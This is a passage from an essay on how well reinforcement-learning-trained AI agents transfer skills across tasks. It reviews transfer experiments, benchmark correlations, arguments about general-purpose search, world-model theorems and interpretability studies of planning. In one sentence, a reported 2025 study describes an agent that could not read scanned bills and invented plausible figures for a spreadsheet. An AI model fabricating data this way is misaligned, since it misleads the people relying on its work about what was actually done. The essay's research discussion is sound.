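| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Every copy improved in the environment it was trained in and got worse in all the others. So when Liu and colleagues call an environment good for generalisation, they mostly mean that training in it lowers performance elsewhere by less.

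This partly conflicts with Xi and colleagues' results. Training in ALFWorld raised their 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 34.3%, but lowered the Llama model's score from 38.3% to 30.5%. The Llama model had already seen examples from WebShop, so it may have had more WebShop-specific skill to lose. The models and training settings also differed. Because the effect changed sign between the two models, it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen in a real office.

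Liu and colleagues found that two properties of an environment were associated with smaller losses. One was the amount of information in each state, measured by the length of the text the agent had to read. The other was planning complexity, estimated from the average number of steps an agent took, with every failure counted as the maximum of 50. Training in SciWorld and Sokoban, which had high planning complexity and fairly long descriptions, did the least damage overall. Realism mattered surprisingly little. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve fetching and using objects, but agents trained in ALFWorld did worse in SciWorld than agents trained on box-pushing or shopping.

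Four environments are too few to establish a pattern like this, so Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of information directly. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. The model's success rate in ALFWorld was 21.9% before WebShop training, 17.0% after training without these details, and 25.8% after training with them. Adding the details usually helped in other cases too, although some scores in Sokoban fell.

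Practice at picking out what matters probably carries over. A clerk with a crowded inbox needs this skill, but it differs from thinking of a new subgoal. Planning complexity is more relevant to open-ended subgoals, because finding useful intermediate results helps an agent on a long task. But the evidence that practice with complex planning carries over is much weaker, because Liu and colleagues did not manipulate planning complexity, and their estimate of it rises when an environment is hard for any reason.

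### Step-by-step thinking

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with this turned off. The agent trained on Sokoban got much better at Sokoban, reaching about 75% instead of 50%, but it reached only 9.2% in ALFWorld, compared with 20.0% for the agent trained with reasoning. It was also worse in WebShop and SciWorld. The most extreme case was an agent trained on household chores, which succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with reasoning and 1.0% without.

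This resembles Rasmussen's distinction between rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. A rule that links a situation directly to an action can work very well where the agent learned it but be useless elsewhere. An agent that writes out its goal and considers its options can draw on both when the situation changes. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, though. Liu and colleagues turned reasoning off in both training and testing, and reasoning may help with unfamiliar tasks however the agent was trained. To separate these effects, they would have to train agents without reasoning and test them with it. In a few cases, mostly in Sokoban, agents without reasoning did better on unfamiliar tasks.

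### Earlier training protects what it covers

Liu and colleagues also had a version of Llama that had received only a short period of RL in WebShop, without the worked examples. RL in Sokoban cut that version's success in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the version with the examples fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The examples from ALFWorld and WebShop were the model's own attempts, which the researchers had not filtered for success, so mere exposure to an environment seems to have helped preserve the skill.

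Sokoban was not among the examples, and the effect there was the opposite. After RL in WebShop, the unprepared version's success in Sokoban stayed at about 13%, while the prepared version's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. The scores are low and the differences small, but if the effect is real, training a model on a fixed list of task families makes it more reliable at those and worse at the rest. That is a reasonable trade if the list covers nearly all the valuable work, but not if much of the value is in rarer tasks outside it.

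### Mathematics, code and law

School and professional subjects differ from each other more than these small simulated worlds do. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their pre-RL versions on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, and fields such as law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in others.

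Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domains they had trained on, while one programming model improved by about 25 points in programming and 24 points in everything else. Because the developers had used different data and methods, Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems, and a third on 40,000 questions that required knowledge of other subjects.

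Training on mathematics also made the model better at programming, which is plausible because both involve long chains of exact steps. But the copy trained on mathematics and the copy trained on programming both got worse at questions about subjects such as law and medicine. Even the third copy, which was trained on those questions, got worse at them, though it improved at mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that subjects like law and medicine share no pattern of reasoning, so practice in one does little for another.

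Mathematics and programming look like neighbouring task families, while law, medicine and finance look like separate ones. Poor transfer is only weak evidence against a general method, though, because the tests depend heavily on facts. Practising algebra cannot teach a model the contents of a statute, and a clerk with an excellent general method would also fail a closed-book exam on customs law.

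Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. One model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, fell from 3.3% to 1.3% after it was trained for finance. Guessing would score far higher, so the model was probably giving answers in a form the grader could not read.

The results also depended on the starting model. Mathematics training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores by 3.1 points in mathematics and lowered them by 1.8 points elsewhere, but it raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. In the original experiment, the gap between mathematics and everything else widened as training went on and then levelled off.

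### Do larger models transfer more?

The leading companies' models are far larger than these and train in thousands of environments instead of one or two. A larger model could learn a general method more easily because it already has more of the skills that the method combines. But it could also have room for thousands of separate procedures that don't interfere with each other, which would reduce its need for a general method.

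Comparisons among small models do not show that larger ones transfer better. Xi and colleagues' larger model transferred almost exactly as much as the smaller one. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same families, up to 32 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones gained more in the domains they had trained on but did not generalise better. Neither comparison included a model close in size to the best ones.

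In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a large open model, GLM 4.6, with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a simulated shop for computer parts. Its success rate on other tasks at the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on outside benchmarks. Its score on another test of customer service rose from 68.7% to 76.1%, which is not very surprising. Its score on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the number of Toolathlon tasks it completed on all three attempts rose from 10 to 19.

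Training on customer support seems to have taught the model something useful for quite different work. After the training, it took 33 steps per task instead of 28, so it may have become more persistent or more careful about checking, which could help in almost any occupation. But some of Toolathlon's tasks also involve online shops, and Mehta and colleagues give results for each kind of task only after training, not before, so it isn't clear where the improvement came from. Nobody trained the same model directly on tasks like Toolathlon's either, so there is no way to calculate $T$, and the 6.8-point improvement could be most of what direct training would achieve or a small part of it. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells environments like this one.

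Two other developers got conflicting results with large models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an automatic system that built 1,827 environments, with tasks such as planning a three-day trip under complicated budget rules. RL on these tasks alone improved DeepSeek's model on tool-use benchmarks with unfamiliar tools, but RL on only programming and web search did not. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), however, RL on more than 100,000 programming tasks also improved that model at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two developers started from different models and used different tests. DeepSeek's trip-planning tasks also resemble the tool-use benchmarks in form, because the agent calls a set of functions in both, so DeepSeek's result might reflect either the variety of the environments or just this similarity.

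Some evidence also suggests that models can transfer parts of the problem-solving process. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that learned to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands. Its predictions also became more accurate in three areas outside the training: software engineering (from 52.0 to 63.5), web search (from 20.2 to 32.0) and calls to other tools (from 53.5 to 58.5). Predicting the effects of actions is part of choosing actions for their effects, although the model did not choose any actions here. These gains appeared within the first ten steps of RL, so quickly that the training may have brought out knowledge the model already had, or taught it what kind of answer the grader rewarded.

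*Connect the Dots* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which a small model practised series of related tasks and could learn from the earlier tasks in each series. The model then improved in some environments it had not trained in. If this result holds at larger scales, developers could train a general ability to learn on the job, which would matter more for rare task families than any particular skill would.

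### The common factor in benchmark scores

Outside researchers cannot remove law from the training of a leading company's model, but they can look for patterns in models' scores. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and so do AI models. When Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models, the median correlation was 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

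Because the scores agree so well, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it.

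Epoch AI gives two possible explanations, both of which would produce similar tables of scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve each one separately because customers want all of them.

A simple model shows how easily the contingent world could produce a high correlation. Suppose that skill at law and skill at chemistry have nothing to do with each other, except that developers improve both every year. Let $V_t$ be the variance in scores due to models' release dates, and $V_e$ the variance due to everything else, with both the same for law and chemistry. The correlation between the two scores is then

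$$r = \frac{V_t}{V_t + V_e}$$

If release dates account for three-quarters of the variance, the correlation is 0.75 even with no transfer. If researchers compared only models from a period a third as long, $V_t$ would fall to a ninth of its value and the correlation to 0.25. Epoch AI warns about this problem in its own data, where one benchmark includes models from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

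The scores that do not fit the common factor may be more informative. Epoch AI found a weaker second pattern, in which some models did well at agent tasks but relatively badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this apparently did not make Claude exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Other analyses disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two from 2023, in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilić found one.

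Epoch AI suggested testing models on something unusual and checking whether the common factor still predicts their scores. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. Epoch has since made a benchmark from *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game about exploring a wilderness, and it plots models' scores against those the Index predicts.

The game also gives some evidence of how leading models handle unfamiliar work. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the rulebook, a card database and a map, encouraged them to take notes, and asked them to score as highly as possible in the last fifth of their games. None improved over 30 games, and all scored far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. If practice in many environments had taught these models a good general way to master new tasks, we would expect some improvement. But this is only one game,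 and the companies have since released stronger models.

### Programming as a route through many occupations

A model could also improve at many kinds of work because it uses the same tool for all of them. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers and four AI agent systems doing the same 16 tasks, including analysing stock prices, checking attendance records and designing a logo. They divided each recording into steps and compared them.

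People and agents shared 83% of their steps in broad outline, nearly always in the same order. But people used spreadsheets, slide editors and design programs, while agents wrote code for 93.8% of the work. They wrote programs to make slides and web pages, without looking at the result as a designer would. At a more detailed level, 34.9% of agents' steps matched those of people who also used code, but only 7.1% matched those of people who didn't.

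Training on code could raise scores in accounting, administration and design at once, because agents turn tasks in each field into programming. This is a third possible explanation for broad improvement, between a general problem-solving ability and separate training for each occupation. The researchers estimate that 82.5% of the computer-based occupations they studied need programming skills for some of their work, although only 12.2% focus on engineering.

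Whether that makes programming one task family is debatable. Loading a spreadsheet and adding up a column is a familiar office procedure. Writing a program for a problem nobody has solved involves dividing the problem into parts and deciding what each part should achieve, which can require open-ended subgoals. Most tasks in the study were of the familiar kind. Agents failed more often than people, especially when programming was a poor way to do the work. For example, one agent could not read the figures in scanned bills, so it invented plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet. These were 2025 systems. Newer ones are better at vision and at using ordinary programs, so they may depend less on code.

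The researchers also gave agents the steps a person had followed, which can help distinguish a missing subgoal from a missing skill. With these steps, the agent working on the scanned bills opened them one at a time, recorded the figures from each, and then combined them correctly. The steps did not help an agent that had failed to find the right files for a data analysis, probably because it already had the steps but couldn't carry one of them out. When a person collected the files for it, the agent completed the analysis correctly.

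## Does competence at varied work require general-purpose search?

A model that does well in many occupations may have learned thousands of procedures, or it may use general-purpose search, a single way of finding plans that works for almost any task. Test scores and transfer experiments have not settled which is true. In 2022, johnswentworth argued on theoretical grounds that training on varied problems tends to favour one compact method, which is a reason to expect general-purpose search.

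The argument starts with how people cope with odd jobs, then moves to how search can be efficient and what training tends to produce. Critics have objected to every step.

### One-off problems

johnswentworth begins with an acquaintance called Benito, whose work over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He did most of these things only once and did them decently. People therefore seem to have some general ability to solve problems, and part of it is finding promising plans.

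But the list may make the work look more varied than it was. Finding housing for 13 people involves looking through listings, phoning landlords and paying deposits, which many people have done before. Ivan Vendrov, who disputed much of the argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), also thinks humans succeed mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge, and much less because individuals are good at searching. Benito could look up how to ship books, or ask someone. Success at varied tasks is therefore weaker evidence of search, although Benito still had to work out which pieces of other people's knowledge he needed.

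Thane Ruthenis, replying to johnswentworth, added that the world itself pushes agents towards generality. Agents often meet circumstances so unlike any they have faced that they could not have memorised even a nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, only agents that can solve new problems survive. Ruthenis saw a similar pressure in machine learning, where developers mostly avoid repeating training examples, and expected it to be much stronger for agents that have to succeed in entirely new environments.

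This is a good point about evolution, but it applies less directly to office work. A new example can still belong to a familiar task family, so new examples alone don't require search. An office agent can also pass a strange case to a person, which is rarely an option for an animal facing a new predator. The pressure toward general-purpose search is strongest if developers train the agent on many unfamiliar task families and score it on finishing the job without help.

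### Finding good places to look

Efficient search needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first. Most are useful only for certain problems. For example, heading toward the destination helps a driver but not someone moderating an online debate. If every new task needed its own heuristics, and a system had to learn them all in training, general-purpose search would have little advantage over a long list of task families.

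johnswentworth replies that general methods for generating heuristics exist. The best understood is relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the solution as a guide to the original one. In route-finding, for example, the traveller can ignore the roads. The shortest route is then a straight line.

Suppose the pump factory's van has to reach a port that is 16 km away in a straight line. Roads from the factory lead to three towns, A, B and C. For each town, the search algorithm A* adds up the road distance from the factory and the straight-line distance to the port, then explores the town with the lowest total first.

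| Town | Road from factory | Straight line to port | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 km | 10 km | 22 km |
| B | 10 km | 10 km | 20 km |
| C | 4 km | 20 km | 24 km |

A* starts with B, but the road from B to the port winds around a mountain for 20 km, making the whole route 30 km. It then tries A and finds an 11 km road to the port, which makes that route 23 km. It can stop there because no road is shorter than a straight line, so any route through C must be at least 24 km. An algorithm that explored the nearest towns first would have started with C and perhaps continued to several villages beyond it, all in the wrong direction.

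The heuristic was wrong about B, but it still saved work. It came from removing a constraint from the problem, so nobody had to learn it from experience of these roads. The purchasing clerk who put the deadline first and left price until later relaxed a problem in the same way.

One reader, Leon Lang, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction. The clerk could just as well ignore the deadline, and would then find a cheap bearing that arrives six months late. Choosing which constraints to keep takes some understanding of the problem, so relaxation explains only part of how people find heuristics.

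johnswentworth partly answers this by observing that good heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance works for most pairs of places on a road map. Someone with a crowded calendar should find a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. The same few constraints keep causing difficulty, so a person who knows an environment well knows which ones to consider first. For the same reason, it is worth storing the solutions to subproblems that come up often.

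This observation supports both views of work. It explains how one planner could pursue many goals, but it also means that a system could learn a finite set of heuristics for each workplace and do well there without being able to generate new ones. A hospital and a pump factory have different constraints, so moving between them would still require learning. The small models in the transfer experiments fit this pattern, since they did well on harder tasks in a familiar environment but much less well in new environments.

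### Does training favour a compact method?

The last step in the argument concerns neural networks, which have huge numbers of adjustable parameters. johnswentworth argues that a method that needs only a few of them leaves the rest free to vary, so many settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. As a toy example, imagine a network with ten on-off switches. A compact method that needs four of them in particular positions works in 64 of the 1,024 possible settings, while a bulkier method that needs eight works in only four.

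General-purpose search is compact because a network that has learned it can use the same process on each subproblem in a plan, rather than learning a separate process for each one.

Vendrov objects that this confuses a short program with one that training is likely to find. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it until it happens to be in order, but with ten items that takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because they save them time. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters, optimizes results within a fixed amount of computation. A large set of heuristics might make better use of the available computation and memory than search does.

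The design of language models adds to the difficulty. *Searching for Search* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that information in a transformer, the standard kind of language model, passes through a fixed number of layers for each token. A layer can't send its output back to itself. If search needs the same operation eight times in a row, the network may have to learn that operation separately in eight places, which would make search less compact.

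The strength of this objection depends on what training favours. Vendrov thinks it favours small parameter values, which need not mean a short description. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two might be nearly equivalent, but had only preliminary mathematics to support this. Vendrov also made an exception for problems with few shortcuts, such as random mazes, where search may be the best use of computation. The point about generating heuristics in johnswentworth's post made Vendrov substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks, but Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness.

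AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches through tens of thousands of positions before choosing a move. AlphaStar plays the strategy game *StarCraft II* at a very high level, and Vendrov thinks it very unlikely that it weighs up many possibilities before acting. If Vendrov is right, AlphaStar shows that heuristics can handle a complicated environment without search. But it practised one game an enormous number of times, so its success doesn't show whether heuristics can also handle an unfamiliar environment.

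### What counts as search?

Part of this disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word only for processes that evaluate many candidates and return the best. By that definition, people hardly search at all, since someone solving a hard problem may consider only a few dozen possibilities. johnswentworth uses it for any process that accepts a broad range of goals and returns plans for them, and thinks people mostly do this by dealing with constraints and subproblems.

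Several readers thought the broad definition included too much. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that it seemed to cover a standard formula for fitting a line to data, and another reader thought it even covered a lookup table. johnswentworth answered that it excludes methods that work on only a small number of problems. This addresses the formula, but a big enough table could contain a plan for every goal anyone has ever requested.

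The claim that competence requires search is informative only if the same process must also find plans for goals that are new to the system. If every successful system counts as searching, the claim is trivially true. A table of past requests could not plan for new goals, and neither could a clerk who only knew procedures.

### A planner with a library and one without

Hand-written planning programs make the contrast more exact, because their designers know what is inside them. A hierarchical task network planner has a library of methods for breaking particular tasks into smaller ones, and it applies them until only basic actions are left. A first-principles planner has no such methods and instead uses a description of what each action requires and achieves to search for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.

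Suppose both programs have to find a bearing that fits the pump. The standard bearing is out of stock everywhere, but one supplier has a bearing that is two millimetres too narrow. These are the available actions:

| Action | What it requires | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Order the standard bearing | A supplier has it in stock | A bearing that fits |
| Order the narrow bearing | A supplier has it in stock | A narrow bearing |
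| Ask engineering to approve a sleeve | Nothing | An approved drawing |
| Have the workshop make the sleeve | An approved drawing | A sleeve |
| Put the sleeve on the narrow bearing | A narrow bearing and a sleeve | A bearing that fits |

The task network's library has two methods for "get a bearing that fits". One orders the standard bearing from the usual supplier if they have it, and the other orders it from another supplier who does. No supplier has it, so the program reports that there is no plan. The library may have a method for repairing a worn pump housing that includes getting a sleeve made, but nothing connects that method to a missing bearing.

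The first-principles planner can work backwards from the goal. Two actions would provide a bearing that fits. The planner can't order the standard bearing, so it considers the other action, which requires a narrow bearing and a sleeve. These become subgoals. It can order the narrow bearing, but a sleeve requires an approved drawing, so getting the drawing from engineering becomes another subgoal. The planner has now found a four-step plan, although no designer specified that a missing bearing might call for a sleeve.

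This flexibility requires much more search. If the firm has 50 possible actions at each point, there are 6.25 million sequences of four actions and about 39 trillion sequences of eight. The first-principles planner can avoid most of them by working backwards and relaxing constraints, but the task network only had to check two methods. The planner also depends on its list of actions, and it would have failed too if nobody had recorded that a sleeve makes a narrow bearing fit.

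The designers could repair the library by adding a third method, for bearings that are too narrow. They would then need others for bearings that are too wide or too heavy. It might seem that a finite library must eventually run out, but methods can refer to themselves. Consider a library with two methods for obtaining an item:

1. If the item is in stock, take it.
2. Otherwise, obtain each of its components and assemble them.

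If a pump has ten components, each made of ten parts, and only the parts are in stock, these two methods produce a plan with 111 steps. Components can have components of their own, so there is no limit to the length or number of plans. But every subgoal is to obtain an item, which is a kind of subgoal the designers foresaw. Neither method would produce a step such as asking a competitor to lend some of its stock.

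A method can be broader still. Suppose the library contains a single entry: "To achieve any goal, choose an action that achieves it, achieve whatever that action requires, and then carry it out." With the table of actions above, this finds the plan with the sleeve. The library is finite, with just one entry, and yet the program is now a first-principles planner. (A practical version would also have to stop steps from undoing each other and avoid going round in circles.)

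This makes the distinction between task families and open-ended subgoals less sharp. How well a system handles something new depends much more on how wide a range of goals its broadest procedures accept than on how many procedures it has learned. A language model could learn the procedure "work out what this requires, then try to get that" the same way it learns to fill in a purchase order, and then apply that procedure in jobs its developers never considered.

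### What a competent agent must know about the world

A planner that works from first principles needs to know what its actions will do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent competent at sufficiently varied goals must also have a world model, however it works inside. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. The term has many other meanings, ranging from video generators to learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

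Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities must stay the same over time. The agent sees the full state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices between such sequences, with $n$ greater than 1. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

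Let $p$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate $\hat{p}$ whose error is limited:

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, a questioner asks a purchasing agent to bet on a supplier's next 100 deliveries. With its first action, the agent bets either that "at most 60 will arrive on time" or that "more than 60 will arrive on time", and it succeeds if it is right. The questioner repeats this with 61, 62 and so on. If the agent switches sides at about 80, the supplier is probably on time about 80% of the time. The questioner can infer this number from the agent's choices, even though the agent never has to state it and may not store it anywhere.

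For an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, which achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the largest possible errors are as follows:

| Subgoals in the longest goals | Event with a 50% chance | Event with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 percentage points | 4.7 percentage points |
| 101 | 7.5 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

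Longer goals require a more accurate model. But even an agent that is competent at goals with 101 subgoals could treat an event with a 1% chance as impossible, because the theorem allows its model an error larger than 1%. Richens and colleagues note that such agents need not learn about unlikely events. The theorem therefore gives the least assurance about the rare problems that make up the long tail, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

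The theorem also has an exception for short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after the first action. Such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about any particular probability. For example, a clerk who only has to pick the supplier most likely to answer the phone could always call the one in Leeds without knowing whether that supplier answers 90% of the time or 20%.

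Real agents fail completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues tested their method on such an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the average error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. For partly random agents, $\delta$ must be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the agent only needs to be competent at a much smaller set of goals, namely choices between two sequences.

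An office still doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Suppliers change their habits, and some states can't be reached from others, since a firm that has gone out of business may never come back. But the theorem makes it hard to believe that a system could be reliable at long and varied jobs while knowing almost nothing about the effects of its actions. It is also relevant to finite training, because the original proof requires competence at only $n$ well-chosen goals. A short list of multi-step tasks can therefore be enough to require knowledge that is useful for many other tasks.

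### Why a world model is not yet search

Knowing what actions do and using that knowledge to find a plan are separate abilities. A delivery company could compute the best route between every pair of addresses in advance and give its drivers only a table of turns. A driver could then fulfill many different requests without searching for a route. If a bridge closed, the driver would be stuck, even though someone who studied the table closely could reconstruct enough of the road map to work out a detour.

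Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that an agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. They also mention that people handle some new tasks with quick heuristics or by analogy with similar tasks. So the theorem supports part of johnswentworth's argument but not its conclusion. Researchers have to examine a trained model's internals to find out whether it plans.

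### Rhymes, articles and formulas

Much of the research on planning inside language models uses rhyming couplets, because it is easier to make the second line rhyme if its last word is chosen early. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers on Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model had internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. It normally ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended with "a powerful habit".

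This is planning in a modest sense, because a future result shaped the steps leading to it. But Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed the same couplet without any sign of planning and settled on its rhyme only at the last word. In programming, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. For one mathematical function, it represented the upcoming "2" in the factor $(n+2)$ before it opened the first bracket of the formula. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model used a different approach and got the answer wrong.

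Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter definition of planning, which requires the model's representation of a goal to cause both the goal word and the words that lead up to it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an" only if the next word is something like "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they examined closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it should, and its representation of "accountant" helped cause that choice. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the same kind of representation in smaller models, this often corrected their mistakes.

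The Qwen models planned much less in poetry. Changing the intended rhyme at the end of the first line often changed the last word of the second, but it didn't make the words in between fit the new rhyme any better. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models learned to plan piecemeal, separately for different situations, rather than through a single mechanism. That looks more like a collection of planning habits than general-purpose search. They also suggest that RL might create more pressure to plan, because a model then has to continue from its own earlier words.

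A model can also contain information about a future word without using it, which is a small version of the gap between having a world model and planning with it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. When they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, hardly ever switched and still relied on the last word of the first line.

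Larger models may well plan more. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into sentences. The translations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 also chose "rabbit" ahead of time, though Anthropic warns that they are sometimes false. Choosing a rhyme half a line early is also a much narrower task than finding a substitute for a missing bearing, so even from clear evidence of it we could conclude little about search across a wide range of goals.

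### How many steps ahead?

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested something closer to search. The task is like finding a route on a railway map where several lines of equal length run out from a central station. The model learns which stations are next to each other and has to choose which way to leave the centre to reach the end of one line. The first stations all look equally promising, so it has to trace connections across the map. The study varied the length of the lines and required the model to answer without writing out any reasoning.

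A tiny network trained from scratch learned to solve problems that required up to three steps of planning. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples. These limits are generous, because a model only had to do clearly better than guessing. The number of steps grew very little compared with model size.

Models trained only on five-step problems could also solve problems with up to eight steps, although training directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems failed. The models had apparently learned one operation and could repeat it more times than they had in training. This supports johnswentworth's idea that training can find a compact, reusable method. But training found the method only when the problems were short enough or when it built up to longer ones. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks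 planned at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems.

Some models also represent alternatives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that, in path-finding problems with more than one correct route, models held more information about a correct route they didn't choose than about an unrelated one. For models trained in the usual way, the ratio was about 7.6 on short paths and 1.5 on long ones. Representing an alternative is part of comparing plans, but it doesn't show that the model compared them.

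### Searching on paper

The limit on hidden planning matters less when a model can write out its steps. In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues trained models to trace the route backwards in text before answering. After only 20 training updates, the models solved problems with 20 steps, the most tested. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can work through more steps than its fixed number of layers would otherwise allow.

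Agents doing paid work usually write out their reasoning and see the results of their actions, so the agent as a whole could search even if Vendrov is right that the network itself contains mostly heuristics. The network's heuristics might first produce the sentence "The narrow bearing would fit if something filled the gap." The network might then treat "something to fill the gap" as a goal and suggest a sleeve. Neither step requires much planning inside the network, but together they do what the first-principles planner did.

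A model's written reasoning can also be recalled from its training. Engineering manuals mention sleeves, so a model that has read them may be repeating a familiar remedy. Nathan Helm-Burger, who also replied to johnswentworth, proposed testing whether an agent can generate new heuristics for a purpose or only reuses a few old ones. For a purchasing agent, developers could simulate a firm that has plenty of time but only one lorry, which can carry at most 200 kg. An agent that could generate heuristics would check the weight first, while one that had only learned to start with delivery dates would keep doing so.

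## Can many bounded services replace one general agent?

Different AI systems could do different jobs, just as a company employs different people for accounting, welding and law. Eric Drexler developed this idea into a model called comprehensive AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He defines a service by what it does for its users, and expects a typical service to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

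A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. Its task is limited, but it may need to know a lot of chemistry or history to translate well. Services can also act in the world, as a self-driving car does. If customers want something that no existing service provides, other services design, train and test a new one. Drexler regards this ability to keep adding services as general intelligence, and no single system needs to have all of it.

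He gives several economic reasons to expect AI to develop this way. One is specialisation. People can learn organic chemistry and financial management separately because neither depends much on the other, and the same should be true of machines. Another is that engineers can train and test each part of a divided task in depth, then reuse it. For example, a system that learned about people only from roads would rarely see a child chase a ball into traffic, but a separate service for predicting how people move could learn how children chase balls from playgrounds, where they do it often.

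A general agent that translated documents would need everything the translation service has, plus the ability to plan many other things. That ability would use computing power without improving the translation, so developers who wanted good, cheap translations would tend to remove it. This argument is convincing for translation, where the request determines almost everything about the result, but less so for a purchasing department, where part of the job is working out what to ask for.

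### Would systems that act do better?

The essayist Gwern argues the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" only gives information or advice, while an "agent AI" acts and learns from the results. Gwern argues that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough training data it should be at least as good as any tool. This argument does not show that the additional ability outweighs its drawbacks, but Gwern gives more specific reasons to think it does.

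Under Amdahl's law, if a person takes up half the time a process needs, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the process. A trading firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that didn't. People can also start to make the results worse. In chess contests between human-computer teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

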